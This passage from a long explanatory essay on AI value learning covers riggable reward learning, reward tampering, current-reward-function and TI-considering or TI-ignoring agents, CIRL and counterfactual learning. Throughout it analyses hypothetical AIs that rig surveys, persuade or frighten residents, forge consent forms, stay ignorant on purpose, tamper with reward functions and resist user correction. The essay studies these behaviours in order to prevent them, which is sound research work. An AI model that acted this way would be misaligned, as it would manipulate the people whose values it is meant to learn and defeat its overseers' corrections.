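- 1.5B − 0.5D to the environment where both parents would say "banker";
- 0.5B + 0.5D to each environment where they would disagree;
- 1.5D − 0.5B to the environment where both would say "doctor".

When the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in the environment where both would say it and in the one where only the mother would. The average of 1.5B − 0.5D and 0.5B + 0.5D is exactly B, as in her original rule. The construction works because there are usually more possible environments than histories, which leaves room to choose rewards with the right averages.

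If the parents write down their answers beforehand and reveal both after the child has chosen whom to ask, she learns which of the four original environments she is in, so there is nothing left to average. To restore the averages, the construction has to add twelve impossible environments, in which her choice changes what her parents have already written.

The theorem is therefore weaker than it sounds if the aim is to find out what is right. It guarantees that *some* map generates the same behaviour, but this need not be the map from fixed responses to reward functions. In the child example, it can involve a reward for being one and a half times a banker and minus half a doctor, which nobody proposed as a moral hypothesis. The chess player's process is unriggable, so it has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same behaviour, and an AI that followed the counterpart would also throw the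 game.

Correcting a riggable process algebraically has a similar drawback. Armstrong and colleagues show that any riggable process can be made unriggable by adding a correction to the reward function after each action, so that the average never moves. But the corrected process can end up with reward functions such as 1.5 times one candidate minus half of another. The correction stops the AI from shifting the average, but it doesn't bring the AI's conclusions any closer to the fixed responses.

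### Doing what every hypothesis condemns

Riggable processes have a further defect, which doesn't depend on any view about which reward function is correct. The child in the earlier example knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". Suppose that asking her mother now loses her 1 point under both reward functions. She still asks her mother, because she then becomes a banker and scores 10 − 1 = 9, whereas if she asked her father she would become a doctor and score 1.

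But the banker function would have given her 10 for asking her father and gives her only 9 for asking her mother. The doctor function would have given her 1 for asking her father and 0 for asking her mother. Whichever function is correct, she has done worse than she could have, and she knew this beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*, meaning that one policy is sure to score lower than another under every reward function the AI might learn.

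They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, but that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy do it. A relabelling changes what the reward functions score but keeps the learning process's structure, including which actions and answers lead to which function. It must also preserve averages, so that a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

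The proof constructs the bad case directly. If a process is riggable, then at some point there are two actions, call them *a* and *b*, that lead on average to different reward functions. One can relabel the functions so that every one of them scores *b* exactly 1 point higher than *a*, with these values:

| | Score for doing *a* | Score for doing *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward function learned after *a* | 1 | 2 |
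| Average reward function learned after *b* | −1 | 0 |

The AI scores *a* with the function it would learn after *a*, which gives 1, and scores *b* with the function it would learn after *b*, which gives 0. So it does *a*, although both functions in the table score *b* higher (2 against 1, and 0 against −1). It doesn't compare the two actions under the same function.

Whether a particular riggable AI sacrifices reward depends on what its reward functions score. The child didn't with the original numbers, before the extra penalty. But the theorem means that the structure of a riggable process can't rule it out. An AI that is learning what is right could know that an act is wrong on every hypothesis it takes seriously, and do it anyway because the act leads to a more convenient hypothesis. For example, frightening the residents might be wrong on all its hypotheses. But if only frightened residents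 approve of the reservoir, and the AI takes their approval as final, it may still have a reason to frighten them.

### What the agents did on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, and the mother is two squares east. A pile of money is directly north of the start, and a stethoscope is directly south. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each turn. An agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer is final. If it asks neither, it gives each function a probability of one half.

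The researchers compared two agents. The standard agent follows the rule just described. The counterfactual agent pursues the reward function it would have learned if it had gone straight to the mother, whatever it actually does. This design, a form of counterfactual learning, is meant to be uninfluenceable. To calculate the true scores, the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates through trial and error how much reward each action in each situation will eventually bring. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

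| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own expected score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
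| Both agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Readers can check these numbers by hand, since they follow from the rules. The experiments therefore show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the policies the theory predicts, but not how common riggable learning is in larger systems.

In the top row, the standard agent wastes four turns on a question whose answer it already knows, because its rule counts only answers it has received. An AI with a similar rule about rightness might spend a month collecting signatures from tenants it knows will sign, and then flood the valley. It would learn nothing from the signatures, but it would need them because its rule counts a signature as permission.

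An AI can also act first and steer what it learns afterwards. *Reward function learning*, a 2018 blog post, describes a household robot that can cook or wash, with a lever that determines which of the two its reward function rewards. The robot's best plan is to cook two pizzas and then push the lever to "cooking". Pushing the lever serves only to justify work the robot has already done. The corresponding AI would flood the valley first and collect the approvals afterwards.

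When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. Until it hears an answer, it can count half of the 10 points for taking the money, even though it could predict that either parent would send it to the stethoscope. Similarly, an AI that knew the residents would condemn the flooding might cancel the public meeting and carry on, still treating the flooding as equally likely to be right or wrong. The incentive to stay ignorant depends on the scores. On the grid, the only penalty for taking the money when medicine is correct is the one for the step. If a wrongful flooding scored −10 and a rightful one +10, flooding at even odds would have an expected score of 0, and the AI would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

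*Learning and manipulating learning* describes a more elaborate way to avoid a question. An AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Once it is 99 per cent sure which guard is truthful, it will accept his answer as final. It is already 98 per cent sure that the red guard is truthful, it expects him to say "cake", and death would be easier to provide. So it has a motive to stop investigating. If it is powerful enough, it might instead take control of the red guard, make him say "death", and only then confirm that he is the truthful one. A designer could easily write such a rule thinking it was cautious, for example "accept the residents' verdict once you have verified that the survey is sound".

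When the four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, not to bring about either answer. It expects to score 5.2, but half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks further to ask the mother and averages 5.0. An AI that surveyed whichever residents replied fastest, and treated their replies as the fixed responses, would make the same mistake as the standard agent. It would rate its survey a success because its learning process doesn't count the answers of the people it didn't reach.

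### What an uninfluenceable AI may still do

A learning process can be uninfluenceable and still be bad. *Reward function learning* gives an example in which a robot can ask an adult or an infant what to do, and the infant answers at random. "Do what the adult wants", "do what the infant wants" and "do the opposite of what the adult wants" are all uninfluenceable, as is a process that starts with one reward function and never updates it. Each process uses a map from facts to reward functions, and the bad ones are bad only because of the choice of map. Rigidification helps because it specifies which facts the map should use, though the designer must still write the map correctly.

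It can also be hard to meet the condition while keeping the AI open to correction. Armstrong and colleagues write that if humans can modify a learning process while it is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, since the AI can affect the modifications. The 2018 post suggests that a little rigging might be acceptable in exchange for other good qualities, and that researchers should try to measure and limit it. This seems reasonable for a system whose designers expect to have made mistakes. But the relabelling theorem also covers slightly riggable processes, so a designer who accepted some rigging would need to check what the AI could gain by it.

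The condition also doesn't stop an AI from manipulating people for other reasons. A comment on *learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an AI that is certain from the start that its reward function counts human smiles. Its learning process is trivially uninfluenceable because it has nothing to learn, but it still has a strong reason to inject people with a drug that makes them smile. The commenter concludes that the mathematical property doesn't do what its name suggests, which is a fair criticism of the name. The property prevents the AI from influencing its own conclusions about what is right, but it doesn't protect people if those conclusions favour drugging them.

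Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a setting in which people's reward functions really do change. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob scores being shown them at −100. Once he has changed, he scores each further showing at +100. An AI that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if the interaction lasts more than two steps, because the later scores soon make up for the initial loss. An AI that uses only Bob's initial reward function will leave him alone.

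However, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI records his initial reward function, judging by that function means feeding him conspiracy theories indefinitely, and his preferences never recover. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their model doesn't specify which of Bob's reward functions should count, and they find that all eight objectives they examine either risk undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. A rigidified definition specifies this by fixing a date and conditions C. If those conditions require Bob to be well informed, his fixed responses may count against the conspiracy theories even though he enjoys them. If the conditions are too weak for that, an AI with a flawless learning process will correctly learn that Bob's fixed responses favour conspiracy theories and will keep showing them to him.

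## Does judging plans by the present estimate remove the motive?

A riggable AI scores each action by the reward function that the action will lead it to learn. One repair, called *current-reward-function optimization*, is to make it score every action by the reward function it holds when it chooses. The AI can still learn, and its reward function may change later, but it judges each plan, including the plan's distant results, by its current function.

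Suppose the AI in the valley currently scores flooding at −4. It could spend a week persuading two residents to welcome the reservoir, and it predicts that their answers would raise the score to +2.6. If it judges the flooding by the estimate it will hold when the water rises, persuading them is worth the week. If it judges by its present estimate, the flooding scores −4 whatever the residents say next week, so the AI gains nothing by persuading them.

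### From the Gödel machine to a new objective

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. While working on its task, the program searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than keeping the present code and continuing to search. It makes the rewrite only once it finds such a proof. The utility function is part of the code, so the program can replace that too, but only if the new function is provably better according to the *old* one. A function that gave every outcome the maximum score would rarely pass this test, because a program that adopted it would no longer have a reason to do what the old function rewards.

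Everitt and colleagues think that Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem of an agent that can tamper with its own reward function, and they carry his solution over to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and let Θₜ be the reward function that the agent holds at that time. A standard agent choosing at time k maximizes the expected value of

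Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where the sum runs over all later times t. A current-reward-function agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

The two formulas differ only in their last subscript. An agent can use the second formula only if it can apply its reward function to imagined futures. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this "query access" in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. An agent that only receives a number after each step doesn't have it, because each number comes from whichever function is in place at the time.

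### Following the arrows

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to find motives. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the scores it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision. The agent has a reason to influence something for its effects only if a causal path runs from a decision, through that thing, to a score. But an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another, so finding such a path doesn't prove that the agent has a motive.

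The diagram for the standard agent contains this path:

decision now → reward function held later → later score

Everitt and colleagues conclude from this that a standard agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward function (their Claim 1). It has no such reason if, for example, the function already gives every state the maximum reward.

Under current-reward-function optimization, the later score depends on the reward function the agent has now, so the second arrow in this path disappears. The agent might score better if its present function were different, but that function was set before the decision, so the decision can't change it.

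However, the later function still determines what the agent will *do* later, and its later actions affect the world. So there is another path:

decision now → reward function held later → later decision → later state → score by the present function

This path exists because the agent is inconsistent over time. It might push rocks into a goal area for several steps, then acquire a function that rewards diamonds and push the rocks out again. Similarly, the AI in the valley could spend the spring building a dam and the autumn dismantling it, and each job would be the best plan by its estimate at the time.

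An agent can deal with this in two ways. The first is to predict what its later selves will do and plan around them. Such an agent works backwards. It finds the best final action under each function it might then hold, uses those results to find the best action one step earlier, and continues to the present. At each step it assumes that its later selves will follow their own functions, but it scores the results by the function it holds at that step. Everitt and colleagues call this agent *TI-considering*, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. It has a reason to make its later selves serve its current function, which is similar to Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals.

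A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would make all later decisions using its present function. Its later selves will use whatever functions they then hold, but it ignores this when planning. The problem it solves therefore has no arrow from the later function to the later decision, and the second path disappears as well. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that don't resist interruption.

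### What the claims assume

Everitt and colleagues prove nothing about either agent without some conditions, which they number as follows:

1. The reward function is *private*. It affects the world only through what the agent does.
2. The reward functions that the agent receives are *uninformative* about how the world will develop.
3. Reward functions are *state-based*. The score for a given time depends on the state of the world then, and not on which reward function the agent then holds.

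According to Claim 2, under all three assumptions, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its later reward function is to preserve the present one. "Preserve" is slightly loose, because the later function can differ as long as every plan that is best by the later function is also best by the present one.

According to Claim 3, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its later reward function if the first and third assumptions hold. The second assumption is unnecessary because the agent plans as if its later selves would never look at their reward functions for information.

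Each assumption can fail in practice. If other people can read the agent's reward function, the agent may want to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. If the users' corrections contain news about the world, a TI-considering agent may want to provoke a correction to learn that news. In the valley, the first assumption fails if the AI publishes its current estimate and farmers sell their land because the estimate has begun to favour flooding.

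The third assumption matters most for an AI that is estimating what is right. Suppose its present reward function amounts to "flooding is right if my final survey favours it". An AI that judged plans only by this function would still have a motive to rig the survey, because the function refers to the AI's own later estimate. Rigidification helps because what the residents were disposed to approve of on the first of January doesn't depend on what the AI will come to believe in June. A faithful estimate of their responses therefore won't refer to the AI's later estimate.

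### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the claims on a small grid with one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent moves objects by pushing them. At each step it receives

(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area).

Each setting is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but rocks start at +1 and diamonds at −1. Stepping on either of two squares on the grid flips the sign of the corresponding setting. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both settings.

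| Agent | What it does about its settings | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Changes them so that both are +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Keeps away from the user and from both control squares | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor touches the controls | Diamonds |

The standard agent collects the most reward but does the wrong thing. The TI-considering agent doesn't tamper with the controls, but it walks around the user to avoid being made to want diamonds, because its later self would then undo its work with the rocks.

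The TI-ignoring agent does what the user wants, but partly by luck. It first plans to fetch rocks. Because it starts with a wall on its right and the user directly below it, the short route to the rocks crosses the user's square. The user corrects the settings as the agent passes, and from then on the agent fetches the diamond. If the user had stood in a far corner, the same agent would have had no reason to go there and would have filled the goal area with rocks.

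Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran experiments on an earlier version of this grid, in which the reward function is correct at the start and the agent can change it by pushing a word around, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. There are more rocks than diamonds, so a standard agent quickly learns to push the word and collect rocks. The current-reward-function agent doesn't tamper with the reward function. It earns less reward than the standard agent but does much better at collecting diamonds.

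The researchers built this agent by training two predictors, one for how many rocks would end up in the goal area and one for how many diamonds. The agent maximizes the predicted count of whichever object the current reward function rewards. If it pushes the word by accident, it switches to rocks. The experiment supports the claim that the design removes the motive to tamper. But because the agent began with the right reward function, the experiment couldn't show whether an agent that began with the wrong one would defend it.

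### Which kind of agent is safer?

Opinion on this has shifted. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compared three agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. The first judges the future by whatever function it will then hold. For this agent, it is optimal to adopt a function that gives everything the maximum score, like a chess program that exploits a bug in its text interface to set its own utility to 1. The other two judge by the present function and correspond to the TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents.

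The paper treated the TI-ignoring agent as faulty. That agent doesn't account for how changing itself would affect its later actions, so it is indifferent to such changes and might wreck its own circuits. The TI-considering agent makes only changes that are essentially harmless as judged by its present utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem drops that condition, so it also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

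But the same paper listed two drawbacks of the TI-considering design that matter here. If the designers specified the function badly and try to correct it, the agent will resist. If the agent is supposed to change its function as it learns more, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. By 2021, Everitt and colleagues no longer treated either agent as better overall. They wrote that the choice depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its function from accidents or for the user to be able to change it.

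A designer may also find it hard to tell which kind an ordinary learning algorithm will produce. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value towards

reward now + γ × (value of the *best* next action),

where γ is a discount on the future. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the next action that the agent *actually takes*. If someone keeps overriding the agent's next action, Sarsa's estimates will reflect the overrides, but Q-learning's won't. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show that Sarsa needs a corrective reward to learn the right values through a change of policy, whereas Q-learning needs none.

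Learning from its own actual behaviour can lead a method to take interference into account, but doesn't guarantee it. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that one natural way of extending Sarsa to modified actions behaves like Q-learning, even though Sarsa learns from its own behaviour. Their results concern agents whose *actions* someone modifies, so they are only suggestive about agents whose reward functions change. Still, a designer who wants a TI-ignoring agent should test whether it ignores interference and not rely on the type of algorithm.

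### Fixing the estimate instead of the fact

Rigidification fixes the fact about rightness that the AI is trying to estimate, whereas current-reward-function optimization fixes the estimate that the AI uses to judge its plans. If that estimate is wrong, the two methods can judge the same plan differently.

The proposed dam in the next valley again scores +10 if the fixed responses favour it and −10 if they don't, but this time the AI starts with a probability of 0.6 that they do. By its present estimate, building scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and refraining scores 0.

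People say yes with the same probabilities as before (0.8 or 0.2 if undisturbed, 0.95 if persuaded), and the AI again ignores its own persuasion when it interprets the answer. A yes therefore raises its probability to about 0.86, so the AI builds. A no lowers that probability to about 0.27, so the AI refrains. If the AI asks without persuading anyone, it gets a yes with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

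| Plan | Judged by the later estimate | TI-considering | TI-ignoring | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build without asking | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask honestly, then decide | 4 | 1.12 | 2 | 4 |
| Persuade, then ask, then decide | 6.8 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.9 |

An AI that judges plans by its later estimate persuades, as the naive learner did. The other two AIs don't expect persuasion to make the dam any better, so they don't have the original motive to persuade. But both undervalue asking the honest question, which is the best plan.

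The TI-considering AI counts asking as a loss. There is a 44 per cent chance that the person says no and the AI's later self then refrains from building. By the AI's present estimate, refraining loses 2 points, so asking is worth only 0.56 × 2 = 1.12, compared with 2 for building at once. The AI doesn't treat its later self as better informed. It would rather build at once, and it would lock its probability at 0.6 if it could.

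Now suppose the council requires a consultation before construction. The AI can no longer build without asking, and it values an honest consultation at 1.12 and a rigged one at 1.9. So it persuades people after all, this time to protect an opinion it already has.

Reading the evidence correctly makes this worse. If the AI's later self knows that a persuaded person's answer contains no information, it will keep its probability at 0.6 whatever the person says, and it will build. Persuasion is now worth the full 2 points because it makes the consultation useless. A learner that aims at the fixed responses themselves would ask honestly here because the answer might change its mind, which is the same reason the TI-considering AI makes the answer uninformative.

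This is most dangerous early on, when the AI has just begun to study the fixed responses and knows least about them. If a TI-considering AI can already influence its evidence at that point, it will defend whatever it happens to believe. Defending a good first estimate does little harm and may protect it from vandals. But the designers would have to be confident that the estimate was good before they switched the AI on, and in that case they would hardly need it to learn.

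### The price of indifference

The TI-ignoring AI gives all three plans the same score. It won't fight the consultation, and if the residents correct it, it will follow the corrected estimate from then on. This is an advantage for an AI whose designers expect to have made mistakes.

But the AI also has no reason to ask the residents. If a proper survey lowers the payoff by 0.1, the AI will build without one, even though the survey would bring a net gain of 3.9. The residents have to correct the AI without being asked, as the user on the grid did by standing in its way.

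A TI-ignoring AI also has no reason to keep the evidence sound. By its own scoring, it gains nothing from locking the filing cabinet, backing up the interviews or making sure the survey reaches the farmers. Since it is indifferent, a trivial side benefit can be enough to make it damage the evidence. If persuading the residents would save a little on compensation payments, it will persuade them. If the survey archive takes up disk space that it needs for a flood model, it will delete the archive. Claim 3 means only that the AI has no reason to influence its later estimate for the sake of that influence, not that it has a reason to avoid influencing it.

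A designer could build such an AI by accident. In notes on how to program their agents, Everitt and colleagues warn that it is tempting to evaluate every future the AI can imagine by the best present guess about the intended reward function. That produces a TI-ignoring agent. To value information properly, the AI has to take into account what it would have learned by then in each imagined future. The shortcut looks like a reasonable way to pursue a fixed target under uncertainty, and checking the definition of rightness would not reveal the mistake.

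Acting on a present estimate can also change the people who supply the later evidence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that judges by his initial wishes encourages him, and once he is a poet he hates it. The plan changed what he wants, though the assistant didn't intend it to. Similarly, an AI might flood part of the valley because of a mistaken early estimate, after which the people who minded most move away. A later survey of those who remain would seem to confirm the estimate.

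Repeating the survey may not help. Carroll and colleagues point out that regular retraining may still lock in early preferences, because a person the AI has influenced may sincerely ask to stay as he is. A TI-ignoring AI would accept his answer just as it would accept a correction from someone it had never interacted with.

The present estimate also depends on inputs, which the AI may be able to manipulate. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues noted that their theorem doesn't stop a chess agent from altering the program that reports the game so that the agent seems to be winning when it isn't. Similarly, if the AI's present estimate scores the dam by the number of signed consent forms on file, the AI can judge every plan by that estimate, leave the estimate unchanged, and still forge the forms.

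Hudson's more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) aims to make an agent accept corrections without making it worse at its task. It starts from the same difficulty, that an AI with a partly learned goal often has a reason to avoid further changes to that goal. Hudson proposes predicting how much reward each action would bring if the AI could prevent updates without losing any reward, and having the AI choose the action with the highest prediction, one step at a time. Since the prediction already assumes no update will occur, the AI gains nothing by preventing one. Hudson argues that the resulting goals also discourage deliberate self-modification, and reports that they led to the intended behaviour in gridworlds and, when given as instructions in a prompt, in language models.

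These goals are meant to allow changes that people request through designated channels. That would address an AI's refusal to hear the residents' objections, but would not by itself address an AI that had talked them out of objecting, since they would then use the channel to ask for the reservoir.

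## Can the learning be put beyond the AI's influence?

An AI that judges its plans by its present estimate of what is right has no reason to improve that estimate. A designer might prefer to let the estimate change, but arrange the learning so that only the facts can change it. The AI would then want accurate evidence and would gain nothing by persuading a resident.

A designer can try to put the learning beyond the AI's influence in at least three ways. In *direct learning*, the AI treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and human input as evidence about it. In *counterfactual learning*, the AI tries to find the reward function it would have learned had it followed a fixed, harmless policy. A designer can also freeze the records, so that the AI learns what is right only from evidence that people left before it could act. Each design can make the learning process uninfluenceable,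 meaning that the AI only infers a reward function that the facts have already settled, but each requires the designer to get different things right beforehand.

### A programmer's word as evidence

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described an early version of direct learning. He wanted to build a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that benefits people and doesn't harm them, and he compared three things that such an AI could take its goal to be:

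- The goal is whatever the AI's concept of Friendliness contains. The AI can then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier.
- The goal is one particular description of Friendliness. The AI has no reason to replace the description, but it will also defend it against programmers who want to correct it.
- The goal is something outside the AI, which its description only approximates. A correction is then news about the thing the AI is aiming at, and rewriting the description achieves nothing.

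Yudkowsky recommended giving the AI an outside goal, an arrangement he called "external reference semantics". The fixed responses could be such a goal.

When a programmer types "X is Friendly", this AI treats the words as sensory data, much as it would treat the image of a red ball. In Yudkowsky's example, which uses invented numbers, the AI starts out 90 per cent confident that X is Friendly. He imagines 100,000 possible worlds and sorts them by whether X is Friendly and what the programmer types.

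| The programmer types | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is not | AI's confidence in X afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

The programmer's approval is nearly conclusive because the AI would rarely expect to hear it if X were bad (in only 100 of those 10,000 worlds). If the AI had talked the programmer into approving, approval would be much more likely even if X were bad, so it would be much weaker evidence.

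The programmers' silence about X also counts slightly in its favour, since the AI expects them to speak up more often about bad things. Counting silence this way is reasonable only if the programmers know about X. An AI that had told nobody about its plan to flood the valley would have to recognize that the lack of objections didn't mean the programmers consented.

This AI also has a reason to ask questions. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't, whichever answer is true. So it asks, even though nobody gave it a separate goal of asking.

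Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough. If a program weights its goals by numbers that go up or down when it receives certain signals, those numbers act as adjustable strengths, and the program may come to pursue the signals themselves. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he wrote. Armstrong and colleagues later made a similar distinction precise by asking whether any map from environments to reward functions could have produced the AI's probabilities.

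He also admitted that a young AI's trust in its programmers is circular, since it trusts what they type because they typed that it should. He thought this harmless as long as the programmers are reliable, which the AI can test by checking their other statements. But they can't talk the AI out of a doubt about them. If it reads about human nature and decides that there is a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers overstate everything, nothing they type can make it more than 99.8 per cent confident. If it catches them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it may have to distrust nearly everything they taught it, including their methods for detecting lies. A designer who exaggerated how certain the residents' values were, hoping to make the AI more careful, could therefore cause it to discount everything it hears about those values.

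### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formally modelled direct learning in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that they act at least roughly optimally. A robot that watched people in the morning and adopted the reward function it inferred would end up wanting coffee itself, whereas the researchers wanted a robot that helps people get coffee.

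Their model is a game between a human and a robot, of a kind that researchers also call an *assistance game*. It starts with a random draw of the state of the world and of a parameter θ, which determines the reward function. Both players know the probabilities used in the draw, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the state of the world and choose an action. Both then receive the same reward,

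R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the two actions. They see each other's actions, the world moves to a new state, and the next step begins.

No action in this game can change θ. This matches a rigidified definition well, because the fixed responses are also settled before the AI's first move. The robot can't raise its score by making the human want something easier, since the score depends on the original θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some best pair of policies has both players consider only the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. The robot can therefore compress everything it has seen the human do into a single set of probabilities.

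When a human and a robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the researchers' examples, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, and θ is actually 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

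If she were working alone, she would make two staples. A robot that took this as expert behaviour would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. On average, a θ in that range means a strong preference for staples, so the robot would make 90 of them. Together their 92 staples would be worth 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, which brings the total value to 51.

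People in the valley might do the same. A farmer who thinks the AI cares too little about the cemetery may exaggerate her disapproval of the reservoir to correct the AI. If the AI took her words at face value, it would overestimate how much she disapproves, and it would come closer to the truth if it expected her to be teaching it.

The original method's calculations grow quickly because it treats the two players as one planner, which must specify what the human would do under every possible value of θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, the planner must consider 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations at each step, before counting the robot's actions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant.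 This let them solve larger games, in which the human taught, the robot understood her actions as teaching, and she did better as a result.

But the human in the game knows θ, whereas the valley's residents don't know their own fixed responses. The game also assumes that the human keeps choosing well by the original θ, which a drugged resident no longer does. Malik and colleagues' method relaxes the assumption that the human is rational, so a designer could use a model in which people choose less rationally, but somebody would still have to supply that model.

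### What direct learning guarantees

Everitt and colleagues state what this design achieves in terms of motives. Let Θ* be the intended reward function and let Dₜ be the data that people provide at time t. A direct learner maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θ*),

where Sₜ is again the state of the world. It doesn't know Θ*, so it averages over its beliefs. The data appear nowhere in the formula. They can affect the score only by this route:

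decision now → data → later decision → later state → score by the intended function

The data's influence passes through the AI's own later decision, and the data can contribute only better information to that decision. According to the paper's Claim 4, a direct learner's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. A direct learner would therefore have no reason to persuade the residents in the earlier example.

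The claim rests on three assumptions, which adapt those for current-reward-function optimization. Each of them could fail in the valley:

- *The data are private to the AI* (Assumption 1′). If the water company publishes the survey, the council will read it too. An AI that already thinks the dam is right may then want a favourable survey in order to win over the council, even though the result wouldn't change its own mind.
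- *The data are uninformative about how the world will develop* (Assumption 2′). In the diagram, this means that no arrow runs from the intended reward function to the state of the world.
- *The score doesn't depend on the data themselves* (Assumption 3′). Residents may care about what the records say of them. If they dislike having false answers on file, the AI has a further reason for honesty. If it would please them to see their village unanimous, the AI has a reason to produce unanimity.

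Assumption 2′ is almost certainly false when the target is the fixed responses. The residents' dispositions on the first of January partly cause what they do in June. Someone who loves the valley may block the road to the building site as well as vote against the dam, so the AI can learn from her answers both what is right and where it will meet resistance. The AI may then want franker answers for tactical reasons. This goes beyond the one motive that Claim 4 allows, though it isn't a motive to corrupt the evidence.

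On the grid with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal, and fetches them. If someone adds an untrustworthy source, the learner doesn't change its estimate when it hears from that source.

A direct learner can also prepare for several possible answers. If it hasn't yet learned whether the residents care about the cemetery, it has a reason to avoid plans that would permanently destroy it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this could make direct learners more careful about side effects than TI-ignoring agents, which plan with a single function.

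### What someone would have put in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues introduce counterfactual learning with an envelope. Suppose the designers tell a new AI to maximize one of the following:

- the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago;
- the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour's time;
- the reward that someone *would have* written in this envelope in an hour's time if the designers had not switched the AI on.

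An AI that obeys the instruction that refers to an hour ago can only find out what the envelope contains. If the instruction refers to the coming hour, the AI can write its own reward, so the process is highly riggable. The "would have" instruction makes the process uninfluenceable again, even though the envelope is still open on the table. The AI can put its own message inside, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

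The same trick works on any learning process, however riggable. Call the original process ρ and choose a default policy π. For each environment μ, let

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ),

where the sum runs over all complete histories h. In words, take an environment, imagine the AI following the default policy there, see what the original process would conclude in each history that could result, and average the conclusions. Since the designer chose π in advance, the answer depends only on the environment. The new symbol η_π is therefore a map from environments to reward functions, which is exactly what an uninfluenceable process needs.

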